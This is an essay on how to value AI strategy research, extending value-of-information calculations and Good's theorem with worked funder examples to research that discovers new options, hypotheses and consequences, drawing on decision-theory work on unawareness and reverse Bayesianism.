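# How to value AI strategy research that may find new options and new considerations

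## AI strategy research and the standard value-of-information calculation

AI strategy research is research on which goals and interventions to prioritise so that advanced AI goes well. Many people who do it call it AI macrostrategy. It covers questions such as how a period of very fast AI progress might unfold, which dangers deserve attention first, and what a good outcome would look like. Anyone who funds this work or is thinking of doing it has to compare its value with that of other uses of the same money and time.

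In decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, the standard way to value research is to calculate its value of information, which is the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before. This works well enough for much AI strategy research, but some of that research matters because it finds an intervention nobody had proposed or an argument that reverses a plan. The standard calculation has no obvious place for these gains because it takes the options and considerations as given.

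### Who does the research and what they produce

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pioneered macrostrategy, and it became a core focus of the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed research group at Oxford. *Macrostrategy*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's online EA Forum, defines the field broadly as the study of how present-day actions may influence humanity's long-term future. AI takes up a growing share of the field. In *Macrostrategy research* (2026), a review for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers, Zershaaneh Qureshi writes that it is becoming hard to do serious macrostrategy without giving AI some attention.

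AI strategy research mostly produces essays and reports. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI development could go. Researchers at ACS Research wrote *Gradual disempowerment*, on the risk that people gradually lose influence over society as AI systems take on more of its work. Bostrom argued in a 2013 paper that problems with existential stakes should come first. Forethought, which 80,000 Hours regards as the clearest example of an AI macrostrategy organisation, has published a series on what a good future might contain. Other researchers have supplied concepts or proposed ways to govern a society that includes digital minds.

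80,000 Hours estimates that there are "probably only dozens" of dedicated, AI-relevant macrostrategy researchers. That is a rough guess, and it depends heavily on who counts as "dedicated", since the same review names several employers, including Redwood Research, that mainly do other work. Even if the true figure were a few hundred, the field would be small enough for a single grant to noticeably change how much work gets done.

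Researchers in this field also get little feedback, because they often theorise about AI systems and political dynamics that do not exist yet and cannot easily check their conclusions against reality. 80,000 Hours points to the field's past influence, for instance in getting companies to consider the welfare of AI systems, but a funder has to value the next project in advance, by estimating what it might show.

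Sources define the scope of the field differently. *Four components of strategy research* (MichaelA, Shovelain and colleagues, 2020) defines strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal", and distinguishes it from values research, tactics research and implementation. 80,000 Hours includes work on what the goal should be in macrostrategy. *A case for strategy research* (Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, 2019), an earlier essay from the same group as *Four components*, proposes that the marginal value of each type of research depends strongly on how mature the field is. If that is right, strategy research has no single marginal value, and a funder has to estimate the value of each project separately.

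For that purpose, it is more useful to distinguish research that answers a question somebody has already posed from exploratory research, which looks for options or considerations not yet on the list. *Which questions can't we punt* (2026), an essay by researchers at Forethought, lists open questions of both kinds about the early part of the transition to advanced AI. One is whether AI-driven biological risks are a major challenge in that period. We can say beforehand what the answers might be and roughly which precautions each would favour. Another is "Are there potential challenges we're missing?", and nobody can list the possible answers to that question in advance.

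### Crucial considerations

Exploratory research sometimes aims to find what Bostrom (2014) called a crucial consideration, which is an idea or argument that, if accepted, would overturn a plan or priority rather than just adjust it. *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk given in Oxford in July 2014, illustrates this with a hiker who has a map and a compass and is working out how much water to pour away to travel faster. The amount of water is an ordinary consideration, because it only fine-tunes the plan. Then the hiker notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose and the needle may point anywhere, which makes all the careful reasoning about the exact heading worthless.

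Bostrom also defines a crucial consideration more formally for a utilitarian, someone who judges acts by their total effect on welfare. With that standard of evaluation held fixed, a crucial consideration is one that radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal.

The talk's main example from technology policy is whether to fund nanotechnology. Funding seems good at first because the technology promises advances in medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. But it might also yield new weapons of mass destruction, which is a reason not to fund it. However, somebody will almost certainly develop it sooner or later, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will get there first, which is a reason to fund it after all. But if the responsible developers are already ahead, extra funding only brings the danger closer and leaves less time to prepare.

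Further considerations keep reversing the conclusion. Serious preparation may begin only once a massive project is under way, and a project that starts early, from a lower technical base, will take longer, so an early start could mean more time to prepare. But superintelligence might remove the risks of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would not remove the risks of superintelligence, so it is better for superintelligence to come first. That is a reason to oppose the funding, but open opposition would alienate the scientists whose cooperation matters for more achievable aims. In the slides for the talk, Bostrom replaces nanotechnology with "X-Tech", and the same series of arguments fits other technologies with large benefits and large dangers.

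Bostrom calls such a sequence of arguments a deliberation ladder. Each argument looks decisive but recommends the opposite of the one before, and Bostrom says there is no clear reason to think the sequence has ended. He therefore advises investing in more analysis to find the missing considerations, and avoiding hasty, irrevocable action in the meantime. He adds that a new argument probably changes expected value by less than it first appears to. A funder who took every reversal at face value would therefore overpay for the latest argument.

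### What information is worth

Consider a funder who can make one grant. Programme A yields 100 units of benefit for certain. Programme B has a 0.4 probability of working, which yields 200 units, and a 0.6 probability of backfiring, which yields minus 50. B's expected benefit is 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × (−50) = 50. A funder who has to choose today and wants the highest expected benefit picks A and gets 100.

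Now suppose the funder can learn whether B will work before choosing. With probability 0.4, the funder learns that B will work, switches to it and gets 200. With probability 0.6, the funder learns that B won't work, stays with A and gets 100. The expected result is 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 100 = 140, so the information is worth 140 − 100 = 40 units.

| Policy | If B works (0.4) | If B backfires (0.6) | Expected result |
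|---|---|---|---|
| Fund A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fund B | 200 | −50 | 50 |
| Learn about B, then choose | 200 | 100 | 140 |

The general formula has the same structure. Let *a* stand for an action, *h* for a hypothesis about the world, *e* for a possible result of the research, and *u(a, h)* for how good the outcome is if one takes action *a* and hypothesis *h* is true. In the notation of probability, following Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, the two quantities to compare are:

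Value of choosing now = maxₐ Σₕ P(h) · u(a, h)

Value of choosing after learning = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ Σₕ P(h | e) · u(a, h)

The first line averages each action's outcomes over the hypotheses and takes the highest average. The second does the same for every possible research result, using the probabilities the decision maker would hold after seeing that result, and then averages over the results. The value of information is the second line minus the first. The research is worth doing when this difference exceeds its cost, measured in the same units.

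Perfect information is the limiting case in which the research settles the uncertainty completely. The value of choosing after learning then becomes Σₕ P(h) · maxₐ u(a, h), the probability-weighted average of the best outcome under each hypothesis. Davidmanheim (2019), in *When To Find More Information*, describes the resulting value of information as the theoretical maximum, and cautions that perfect information means the correct answer to the uncertainty in question, not necessarily a full view of the future. Someone weighing a career in finance might learn for sure that their chance of success is 70 per cent and still not know whether they will succeed. For the funder, the uncertainty is whether B works or backfires, and no study of that question can be worth more than 40 units.

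Real studies fall short of the limit. Suppose a study gives the right verdict 80% of the time, whether or not B works. The probability of a favourable report is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. After a favourable report, the probability that B works rises to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73, which raises B's mean to about 132, so the funder switches to B. After an unfavourable report, the funder stays with A. The expected result is 114, so the study is worth 14.

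If the study is right only three times in five, a favourable report raises the probability that B works from 0.4 to 0.5. B's mean is then 75, still below the 100 that A offers for certain. The funder will choose A whatever the study reports, so the study is worth nothing even though it is informative. EA Forum's *Value of information* describes two factors that determine this value, how likely the information is to change the decision and how much better the changed decision would be. With perfect information about B, the probability of a change is 0.4 and the improvement is 100, which multiply to give the 40 units already found.

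### Good's theorem

Neither study had a negative value, and for an ideal Bayesian no free study can. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice made by such a decision maker. An ideal Bayesian assigns probabilities to hypotheses, revises them by conditionalisation, and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Conditionalisation means that a hypothesis's new probability is its old probability given what has just been learned.

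Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. A horse may have one probability of winning given only who its jockey is, and another given everything known about the race. Both may be correct as statements about evidence, so why should a gambler prefer the second? Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of Good's answer in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

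The proof is short. One can split each hypothesis according to the result the research would produce, and rewrite the two values as follows:

Value of choosing now = maxₐ Σₑ Σₕ P(h) · P(e | h) · u(a, h)

Value of choosing after learning = Σₑ maxₐ Σₕ P(h) · P(e | h) · u(a, h)

The expressions differ only in the order of the maximum and the sum over results. The first uses a single action for all results, while the second uses the best action for each result, so its total cannot be smaller. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government choosing between one tax regime for a whole country and the best regime for each state. Choosing state by state does at least as well in every state, and so at least as well overall. The gain is strictly positive when some possible result would make the original choice no longer the best.

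This guarantee is about expected value, and true evidence can still mislead. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. This person correctly learns that it is sunny or windy and goes out, but it is windy, so they get 6 instead of 8. The funder runs the same risk. With the study that is right four times in five, there is a 12 per cent chance of a favourable report on a programme that will backfire, which would leave the funder 150 units worse off than staying at A. The 32 per cent chance of a correct switch, worth 100 units, outweighs this risk in expectation.

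Several assumptions stand behind the result, and most of them have a known case in which the conclusion fails without them.

- The decision maker starts with a given set of actions and a set of hypotheses that exclude one another and together cover every possibility. A person who has not conceived of some possibility at all does not meet this condition, and the guarantee can then lapse.
- The information is free in every sense. Ahmed and Salow count time and lost opportunities as costs alongside money, so a study that holds up a grant for a year is not free even if somebody else pays for it.
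- Gathering the information changes neither the state of the world nor the actions on offer. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello, whose job is to keep a match dry, reports that it is certainly dry because he lit it a little while ago to make sure.
- The decision maker will conditionalise on the result and then choose the best action, and is certain of this beforehand. Skyrms's counterexample is a compulsive loser, who revises every belief correctly and then picks the worst action available.
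- What the decision maker learns is true, and the possible lessons form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true in any given state of the world. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with sixty positions, where a glance narrows the hand's position only to three neighbouring ones. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so it makes "even" look likely exactly when the truth is odd. Someone who will be offered bets on odd and even does better not to look. Whether perception really works like this is in dispute, as Ahmed and Salow acknowledge.
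- Expected utility takes the form that Savage gave it, in which the probabilities of the hypotheses do not depend on which action one chooses. Skyrms shows that the theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which values an action partly by what the action is evidence for. A follower of that theory may refuse a free look at the facts because of what the choice made afterwards would indicate.

A funder who commissions a study of Programme B can satisfy most of these conditions well enough. The probabilities are guesses and the study has a price, but the funder can include the price in the calculation, and the method still works. The first condition is different because it concerns what must exist before anyone can calculate anything. Torsell's reconstruction of the proof starts from a given set of acts and a given set of hypotheses, without explaining where they came from. Davidmanheim,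 who wrote a dissertation on the value of information, reports that in practice people have seldom quantified the relevant variables or properly explored which decisions are available, and he considers that work far more important than the calculation itself. Somebody had to propose Programmes A and B, and somebody had to see that B might either work or backfire, before the funder could calculate the figure of 40.

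## What a fixed list of options leaves out

A decision table has a row for each action, a column for each hypothesis and a payoff in every cell. Exploratory research can add a row by finding a new action, or a column by finding a new hypothesis. It can also change the payoffs by identifying a consequence that had been left out. The discovery value of the research is the expected gain from these changes.

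### Actions, hypotheses and consequences

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, illustrate new actions and new hypotheses with a simplified episode from 1920s Australia. A conservationist wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it or keep uprooting it by hand. Her uncertainty about whether the moth will eat the cactus is ordinary, because she has already listed both possibilities and can give each a probability. A trial in an enclosure might settle the question. But a targeted chemical would be a new action, and the possibility that the moth eats native plants and becomes a pest itself would be a new hypothesis. A trial of the moth's appetite for cactus could easily miss that possibility.

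The same book's example of a new consequence is Iceland's first hydropower plant, which dates from 1904. Some people thought importing coal was a workable alternative, and nobody involved took the climate into account. Steele and Stefánsson consider the decision to build the plant arguably right, although the planners were unaware of one of the best reasons for it. A discovery, like a piece of information, has value only when it changes what somebody does, so knowing about the greenhouse effect would have added nothing to the value of this decision, because the planners chose hydropower anyway.

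New hypotheses and new consequences often arrive together, since a new column matters only if something in its cells is different. But research can also identify a new consequence when the facts are already familiar. For example, the funder may know that Programme A will hire researchers away from another project but never have counted this against A. The payoff for A is then wrong, even though no fact about the world is in doubt.

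Sometimes the discovery changes the standard by which the funder judges payoffs, as when someone comes to think that the welfare of AI systems matters in itself. Such a discovery is harder to value, because moving from A to B may lose 50 units by the old standard but be a large gain by the new one, and the calculation can't determine which standard to use. Steele and Stefánsson avoid the problem by taking a person's ends as given, much as Bostrom held the standard of evaluation fixed when he formally defined a crucial consideration. The calculations below also hold the standard fixed.

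Unawareness also differs from being certain that something is false. In *Preference-Based Unawareness*, Schipper (2013) describes unawareness as a lack of conception and uncertainty as a lack of information, and proposes a test for unawareness based on preferences. Someone who is sure that A has no hidden harm cares only about what a bet pays if there is no harm. Someone who has never conceived of a hidden harm considers neither the harm nor its absence when choosing. The test is awkward to run because offering someone the bet makes them aware of the possible harm. Schipper's example of an investor buying a firm partly avoids this problem, since the investor can choose the firm without having noticed every liability in the fine print.

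### The value of a new action

Let V_best be the expected value of the best option already known, and V_new the expected value of whatever option the research finds. Then:

Discovery value of a new action = E[max(0, V_new − V_best)]

Here E stands for the average over everything the search might turn up. A search counts as zero if it finds nothing, or if it finds an option worse than the best known one, because the funder can decline that option. So the average quality of the finds can be a poor guide to the value of the search. If a search produces an option worth 400 one time in ten, and an option worth 20 otherwise, its finds are worth 58 on average. That is far below the 100 units that Programme A offers, but the search is still worth 30.

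Suppose Programme B in the funder's problem yields 90 instead of 200 if it works, and the other figures stay the same. Even a successful B is then worse than A. The funder will choose A whatever anyone learns about B, so perfect information about B is worth 0. But a search with a 0.1 chance of finding a Programme C worth 400 is worth 0.1 × (400 − 100) = 30 units. A funder who considered only questions about the listed programmes, and paid only for research with a positive value, would fund no research and miss these 30 units.

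With B's upside back at 200, both kinds of research have value. If the funder learns whether B will work and also searches for C, it has a 0.1 chance of ending up with C and 400 units. Otherwise it faces the earlier problem, which is worth 140 to someone who knows whether B will work. The expected result is 0.1 × 400 + 0.9 × 140 = 166.

| Research before choosing | Expected result | Gain over funding A at once |
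|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| Learn whether B works | 140 | 40 |
| Search for C | 130 | 30 |
| Both | 166 | 66 |

The separate gains add up to 70, which is 4 more than the two projects achieve together. The missing 4 units come from the 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 chance that B would work and the search also finds C. In that case, the study alone would have gained 100 units by moving the funder from A to B, but the funder doesn't want B once C is available. A funder who has already paid for the study should therefore value the search at 26, and one who has already decided on the search should value the study at 36.

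Finding options and testing them can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose the search has the same 0.1 chance of success, but would find a Programme D with a 0.25 chance of yielding 400 and a 0.75 chance of yielding minus 100. D's expected value is 25, so a funder who found it and could learn nothing more would stay with A, and the search alone would be worth 0. A funder who found D and could learn whether it works before choosing would switch to it one time in four, gaining 300 over A. The search and test together are worth 0.1 × 0.25 × 300 = 7.5 units, although neither is worth anything without the other. Adding up the values of separate projects can therefore understate the value of a research programme as well as overstate it.

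### Forgotten, dismissed and vague options

Whether an option counts as new depends on who is choosing, and when. Suppose the funder read a proposal for Programme C two years ago and has forgotten it. Steele and Stefánsson say that a person is aware of a possibility in a given decision only if they could factor it in without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this test the funder is unaware of Programme C, and being reminded of it is worth as much as hearing of it for the first time. Steele and Stefánsson accept that for other purposes one might call such a lapse a mere mistake. But for a funder, their broad definition implies that a literature review or a conversation with a colleague can have discovery value even if it produces no original ideas.

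The standard formula can usually value research on an option that the funder knows about but has dismissed. Suppose C is already on the list, with a 0.1 chance of being worth 400 and a 0.9 chance of being worth 20. Its expected value is 58, so the funder passes it over. Perfect information about C is worth 0.1 × 300 = 30, the same as the search for an unlisted C, and the standard formula includes this value. It fails only if the funder has given the good case a probability of zero. Conditionalisation can't raise a probability of zero, so the funder's model would then assign no value to further research on C. The funder would be overconfident, and the remedy is to reconsider the probability. Sometimes, however, the funder has dismissed C because of an assumption that nobody has noticed. Research that exposes the assumption adds a new hypothesis, even though C was already on the list.

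Vague options are the hardest to classify. The funder's list may include "support some other governance project", which is too vague to fund as it stands. To describe such cases, Steele and Stefánsson distinguish expansion, which adds a possibility incompatible with all the earlier ones, from refinement, which divides an existing possibility into more specific ones. A tenant deciding whether to buy a flat may at first consider only whether the rent will go up. Realising that the landlord might sell is an expansion, while realising that interest rates might rise is a refinement, because it splits the existing possibilities into versions with and without higher rates.

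Their examples concern states of the world, and they say only that their approach plausibly extends to options. If it does, turning the vague governance project into a specific one is a refinement. For valuing the research, it matters more whether the funder could already have acted on the vague version. If not, it was never an available option, and the specific project should still be compared with A. But if the funder could have given the money to a trusted intermediary with instructions to find something good, the vague version was available, and its expected value belongs in the baseline. If that value is 150, finding a specific project worth 400 gains 250 units rather than 300.

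### A harm nobody imagined

So far, we have assumed that Programme A is worth 100 units for certain. Suppose that, unknown to the funder, there is a 0.05 chance that A has a harmful side effect which makes it worth minus 300. The true expected value of A is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−300) = 80. That is still more than the 50 units B offers, so a funder who knew only the odds would be right to choose A. If research finds the harm whenever it exists, the funder can switch to B in those cases and get 50 on average instead of minus 300, a gain of 350. The research is therefore worth 0.05 × 350 = 17.5 units.

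In the funder's own model, this research is worth 0, because A is certain to yield 100 and there is nothing left to learn about it. In fact, a funder who checks A in this way and switches when necessary can expect 97.5 units, compared with the 80 they would have got on average without checking. The research may still look like a waste afterwards, because 97.5 is 2.5 less than the original forecast, but that forecast was wrong.

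More generally, the gain from finding a hidden harm is the probability of finding it multiplied by how much better the best alternative is than the original choice once the harm is counted. If the side effect reduced A's value only to 60, A would still be better than B, and finding the harm would be worth nothing for this decision.

Research of this kind usually finds nothing, and in the funder's case that happens 95 times in 100. The real moth wiped out the prickly pear and the outcome was good, but several other animals Australians introduced to control pests did serious damage. A funder who judged such checks by the most recent one would probably stop paying for them.

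### Why perfect information is not an upper limit

If the lists of actions and hypotheses are fixed, research can't be worth more than perfect information, which would let the funder take the best listed action for whichever listed hypothesis is true. But research can also add to the lists. A new action can raise the best payoff under any hypothesis, and a new hypothesis can change the probabilities, the payoffs and the value of choosing now.

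This explains how a search can be worth 30 when perfect information about B is worth 0, and how a study and a search can together be worth 66 when the limit for the original menu is 40. That limit is correct for research about the listed options, but it would be a mistake to apply it to all research and reject any project that costs more. One could calculate a limit that also held for exploratory research from a complete menu, but anyone who had the complete menu would have nothing left to discover.

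Exploratory research may still be worth little. Its value depends on estimates such as the 0.1 chance of finding C, and if the true chance is 0.01, the search is worth only 3 units. Since a fixed list of options no longer limits the answer, someone who favors the research can justify almost any budget by imagining a good enough option that it might find.

In *The value of information and the value of awareness*, Quiggin (2013) uses the term "value of awareness" for the gain from taking previously unconsidered states of the world into account, and treats it as a separate quantity.

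### Small and large worlds

Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory its modern form, meant it to apply only in what he called small worlds. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* describes a small world as one in which the decision maker has a table of states, consequences and actions. Exploratory research can add to any of the three. *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (Binmore, 2007) recounts how Savage explained the idea with two proverbs. In a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large world you have to cross some bridges when you come to them.

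Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reports that Savage thought it would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use his theory where people can't survey in advance everything they might learn. Binmore's explanation is that Savage's axioms require only that a person's judgements be consistent with one another. To make them consistent, people have to work out what they would believe after each piece of information they might receive, and revise their initial judgements when these conflict. Savage revised his own judgements when the economist Maurice Allais showed him that his answers to a set of choices were inconsistent. But people can't do this for information they have no way to anticipate. Binmore remarks, for example, that nobody would argue Newton should have considered that velocities near the speed of light might not add up in the ordinary way.

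It isn't always obvious which worlds are small. Binmore counts a game as a small world almost by definition, because the rules fix what can happen. Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, uses chess to make nearly the opposite point, since no human or computer can follow every line of play to the end. Both descriptions are fair, because a chess player can know every rule and still leave a winning sacrifice off the list of moves they consider. A funder may likewise overlook an option that follows from things everyone knows.

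Binmore still thinks the theory is as good a modelling tool as any available. On that view, the funder's 40 units are the right answer within the small world the funder has drawn up, but we don't yet know how much that small world leaves out.

### The catch-all hypothesis

One objection is that valuing the search for C already brings the unknown option into a model, because it requires assigning a 0.1 chance to finding an option worth 400. Perhaps the standard calculation needs only one more entry, a hypothesis that stands for everything the decision maker has not thought of, which philosophers call a catch-all. Every discovery would then mean learning which part of the catch-all is true, and ordinary value of information would cover the rest.

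Many philosophers have rejected this repair because they see no principled way to give the catch-all a probability. Wesley Salmon wrote of its "utter intractability". On this view, physicists at the end of the nineteenth century could not have judged how well the evidence supported a theory that nobody had formulated. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that one can know useful things about a proposition without knowing its content. Suppose someone who has heard of novels and poetry, but not of short stories, is given a wrapped book. If they know that the giver loves experimental literature, they can infer that the book is quite likely to be something other than a novel or a collection of poems. Physicists who know how often their predecessors' theories have failed have a similar reason to expect that the right theory is one they haven't thought of. De Canson adds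 that the probabilities of familiar hypotheses can be just as hard to judge, so difficulty alone is no reason to exclude the catch-all.

This seems right to me as far as probabilities go.

 

Steele and Stefánsson raise a different worry, that "everything else" makes sense only relative to a complete set of possibilities, which nobody has. A funder can instead use narrower categories, such as "some other programme that we would prefer to A" or "some harm from A that we haven't considered", and draw on past experience to judge roughly how likely each is.

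But a probability alone isn't enough for the funder to decide what to do. Suppose the funder is almost sure that an unlisted programme worth 400 exists. If "the best programme we haven't thought of" were a row in the table, the formula would rank it above A, even though the funder can't fund a programme nobody has identified. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2014) models repeated decisions by someone who doesn't know all the available actions. She can take only the actions she is aware of, plus a special action called "explore". Unknown options enter the model only as possible results of exploring.

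The catch-all also lacks payoffs. In Steele and Stefánsson's table for the tenant, the outcomes in the catch-all column are question marks. Suppose the funder gives a probability of 0.05 to "something we haven't thought of", and let x and y be the unknown values of A and B if it is true. As long as A remains the better choice overall, finding out is worth 0.05 × max(0, y − x). If x is minus 300 and y is 50, this is the 17.5 units from before. If the surprise affects both programmes equally, or favours A, finding out is worth 0. The probability is the same in every case, so it can't determine the research's value on its own.

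Filling in an average payoff doesn't fully solve this, because the value of investigating comes from differences between the possible surprises, which averaging removes. Suppose A has a 0.05 chance of a hidden harm that makes it worth minus 300, and a 0.05 chance of a hidden benefit that makes it worth 500. The average over the two surprises is 100, exactly what A is worth without them. A funder who entered a single catch-all with a payoff of 100 would see nothing to gain from investigating it. Yet finding the harm whenever it exists is worth 17.5 units, because the funder would then switch to B, and otherwise keep A.

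Hammond, who rejects the idea of a universal list of states, suggests a way to supply the missing numbers. He cuts the decision tree off where detailed analysis stops and attaches a subjective estimate of what the rest is worth. Chess programs such as Stockfish have relied on estimates of this kind for positions they can't analyse to the end. The funder could do the same for the result of a search, and the 0.1 and the 400 are such estimates. A chess program's designers can test its estimates against the results of many games, but the funder has only the record of earlier searches from which to judge how often they found something and how much the finds were worth.

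## How decision theory values becoming aware of something new

A funder who allows for undiscovered possibilities has to guess their probabilities and payoffs, but some sets of guesses are more consistent than others. Economists and philosophers have studied how people should revise their probabilities when they become aware of something new, and how they can allow for such revisions beforehand.

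### Adding a possibility to the list

Ordinary learning rules out possibilities. Someone who learns that a die did not land on six raises the probability of each other face from 1/6 to 1/5, so those five stay equally likely. Becoming aware of something new adds a possibility. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes reversing the process for this case. The old probabilities all shrink by the same proportion to make room for the new possibility, so the ratios between them don't change.

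Suppose the funder thinks of a third outcome for Programme B, in which governments copy it and it yields 1,000 units, and gives this a probability of 0.1. Reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratio between the probabilities of working and backfiring at two to three, so they shrink from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.36 and 0.54. B's expected benefit rises from 50 to 145, so the funder switches from A to B and gains 45 units by its new estimates. If the funder had instead given the third outcome a probability of 0.05, B would be worth 97.5, less than A's 100, and the funder would stay with A. The choice therefore depends on the probability of the new outcome, which reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine.

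Discovering a new action affects probabilities differently from discovering a new consequence. Karni and Vierø define a state of the world as a full list of what each action would lead to, so two actions with two possible consequences make four states. Adding a third consequence makes nine states, and the five new ones take probability from the old four. Adding a third action instead makes eight states by splitting each old state in two, so no old probability has to fall. For example, discovering Programme C would divide "B works" into a case where C also works and a case where C fails, and their combined probability would still be 0.4.

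The rule also covers possibilities that someone has given a probability of zero, which conditionalisation can't raise. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the water and the fever, but did not think the water could contribute to the fever. When they learned of the link, they could have moved probability to it from their other hypotheses, keeping the ratios between those hypotheses the same.

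### When a discovery is also evidence

The rule is plausible when the new possibility has no bearing on the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, object that a discovery is often evidence about hypotheses a person already had. Before Einstein, physicists could already ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. Becoming aware of special relativity, and then accepting it, changed the relative probabilities they gave to the two answers.

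Steele and Stefánsson's book gives a simpler case from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are about to see someone toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you realise some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads should stay at 0.5, but the lion should fall below it, so the ratio between the probabilities of these two old possibilities has to change.

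This can happen to the funder too. The funder might give B only a 0.4 chance of working because a similar programme closed after a year. A colleague then points out that the programme's host may have closed it to save money, which the funder had never considered. The closure is now weaker evidence against B, and the funder might reasonably raise B's chance to 0.7. B's expected benefit becomes 125, and the funder gains 25 units by switching to B. If the funder had kept the old two-to-three odds of B working, it would have missed this gain.

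One could try to defend the rule by dividing such episodes into two steps. The person first adds the new possibility and keeps the old ratios, then revises those ratios using ordinary evidence. Steele and Stefánsson consider this artificial, because nothing new happens between the steps to prompt the revision. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) nevertheless builds a formal theory on a similar combination, in which reverse Bayesianism is the special case where growing awareness brings no ordinary evidence. Either way, the funder has to judge how much a discovery bears on the old hypotheses, and reverse Bayesianism doesn't help with that judgement.

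The source of a discovery can matter too. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes that one party may have strategic reasons for making another aware of a possibility. An applicant who tells the funder about an unexpected benefit of B may have kept quiet about an unexpected harm. So the funder has to ask why the applicant mentioned this possibility and not others, and the answer may change the old ratios.

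### Allowing for the unknown in advance

In the 2010 theory, people never expect to discover anything, however often they have done so before. They treat the current list of consequences as complete, so they would pay nothing for exploratory research. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) removes this limitation by adding "none of the above" to the list. A person can then say how likely each action is to lead to a consequence she can't yet describe, and assign that consequence a utility.

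*Unintended Consequences* (2026) uses a similar idea for someone who learns by acting. In a simplified form that ignores later choices, the value of an action is:

Value of an action = (1 − q) × (expected value over known outcomes) + q × v

Here q is the probability that the action leads to something unforeseeable, and v is the value the person puts on that. If q is 0 for Programme A and 0.2 for Programme B, A is still worth 100 and B is worth 0.8 × 50 + 0.2v, so the funder should choose B only if v is above 300. If A were worth 60, v would only have to be above 100. *Unintended Consequences* makes the general point that the prospect of a novel outcome is attractive only when the known outcomes have a low expected payoff.

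Karni and Vierø give the example of a patient choosing between an old medicine and a new one. The new medicine did better in trials, but it may have side effects that nobody has thought of. The patient might bet that the new medicine is more likely to succeed, yet take the old one. If she believed that success and failure were the only possible outcomes, these choices would contradict each other. Together they show that she is aware of her own unawareness and thinks the new medicine is more likely to surprise her.

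Karni and Vierø interpret the utility of the unknown as an attitude, such as fear or excitement. There is some evidence that such attitudes affect choices. Karni and Vierø report that one experiment found no sign that becoming aware of new possibilities changes people's attitudes to risk, while another found that it does. Subjects in the second experiment may have been reacting to the prospect of further surprises.

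Excitement is a poor reason for a funder spending money on other people's behalf to choose B. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can evaluate the unknown on much the same grounds as anything else, including past experience. Their example is a policy maker deciding whether to put reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. She might prefer to go ahead under every outcome she can list, but still decide against it because unforeseen effects of large technological changes have often been bad. The funder could likewise estimate v from what earlier surprises were worth.

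A discovery can also change how much a person thinks remains unknown. Karni and Vierø note that as explorers mapped the Earth, fewer regions remained to be found, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA answered some questions and opened up many others. Suppose the funder discovers a new possible outcome of B and gives it a probability of 0.1. These are three of the ways in which the other probabilities could change:

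| | B works | B backfires | Newly discovered outcome | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 0.32 | 0.48 | – | 0.20 |
| Less seems unknown | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| As much seems unknown | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| More seems unknown | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The ratio between the probabilities of B's two original outcomes is the same in every row, so this part of reverse Bayesianism holds. But the theory doesn't determine which row is right. In *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), people can also learn about their own unawareness from a discovery. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) models a person who samples objects that may be of a new kind. Even drawing a familiar object can change how likely the person thinks they are to find a new kind.

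The theory covers unknown consequences of known actions, and Karni and Vierø leave the anticipation of new actions to future work. This is a large gap for exploratory research, because the two kinds of discovery affect value differently. A funder who chooses B has to accept its unknown consequences, so v can be negative, but a funder whose search turns up a bad new programme can decline it.

### Expected changes of mind

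Steele and Stefánsson propose a constraint on a person's estimates before a discovery, called awareness reflection. If she expects to become aware of more possibilities without becoming less rational or less informed, her present probability for a claim should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have afterwards. In the simplest violation, she thinks there is a 0.6 chance of sun tomorrow but is sure she will lower this to 0.5 once she has thought of more kinds of weather. A bookmaker could sell her a bet for 0.6 that pays 1 if it is sunny and later buy it back for 0.5, so she would lose 0.1 whatever the weather.

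If the funder expects a search to make B look better on average, it should therefore think better of B already. The search can still have value. For example, it might have a 0.2 chance of raising B's expected benefit from 50 to 150 and a 0.8 chance of lowering it to 25. The average is still 50, but the funder would switch from A, with an expected benefit of 100, to B if B rose to 150, and would stay with A otherwise. The search is therefore worth 0.2 × (150 − 100) = 10 units.

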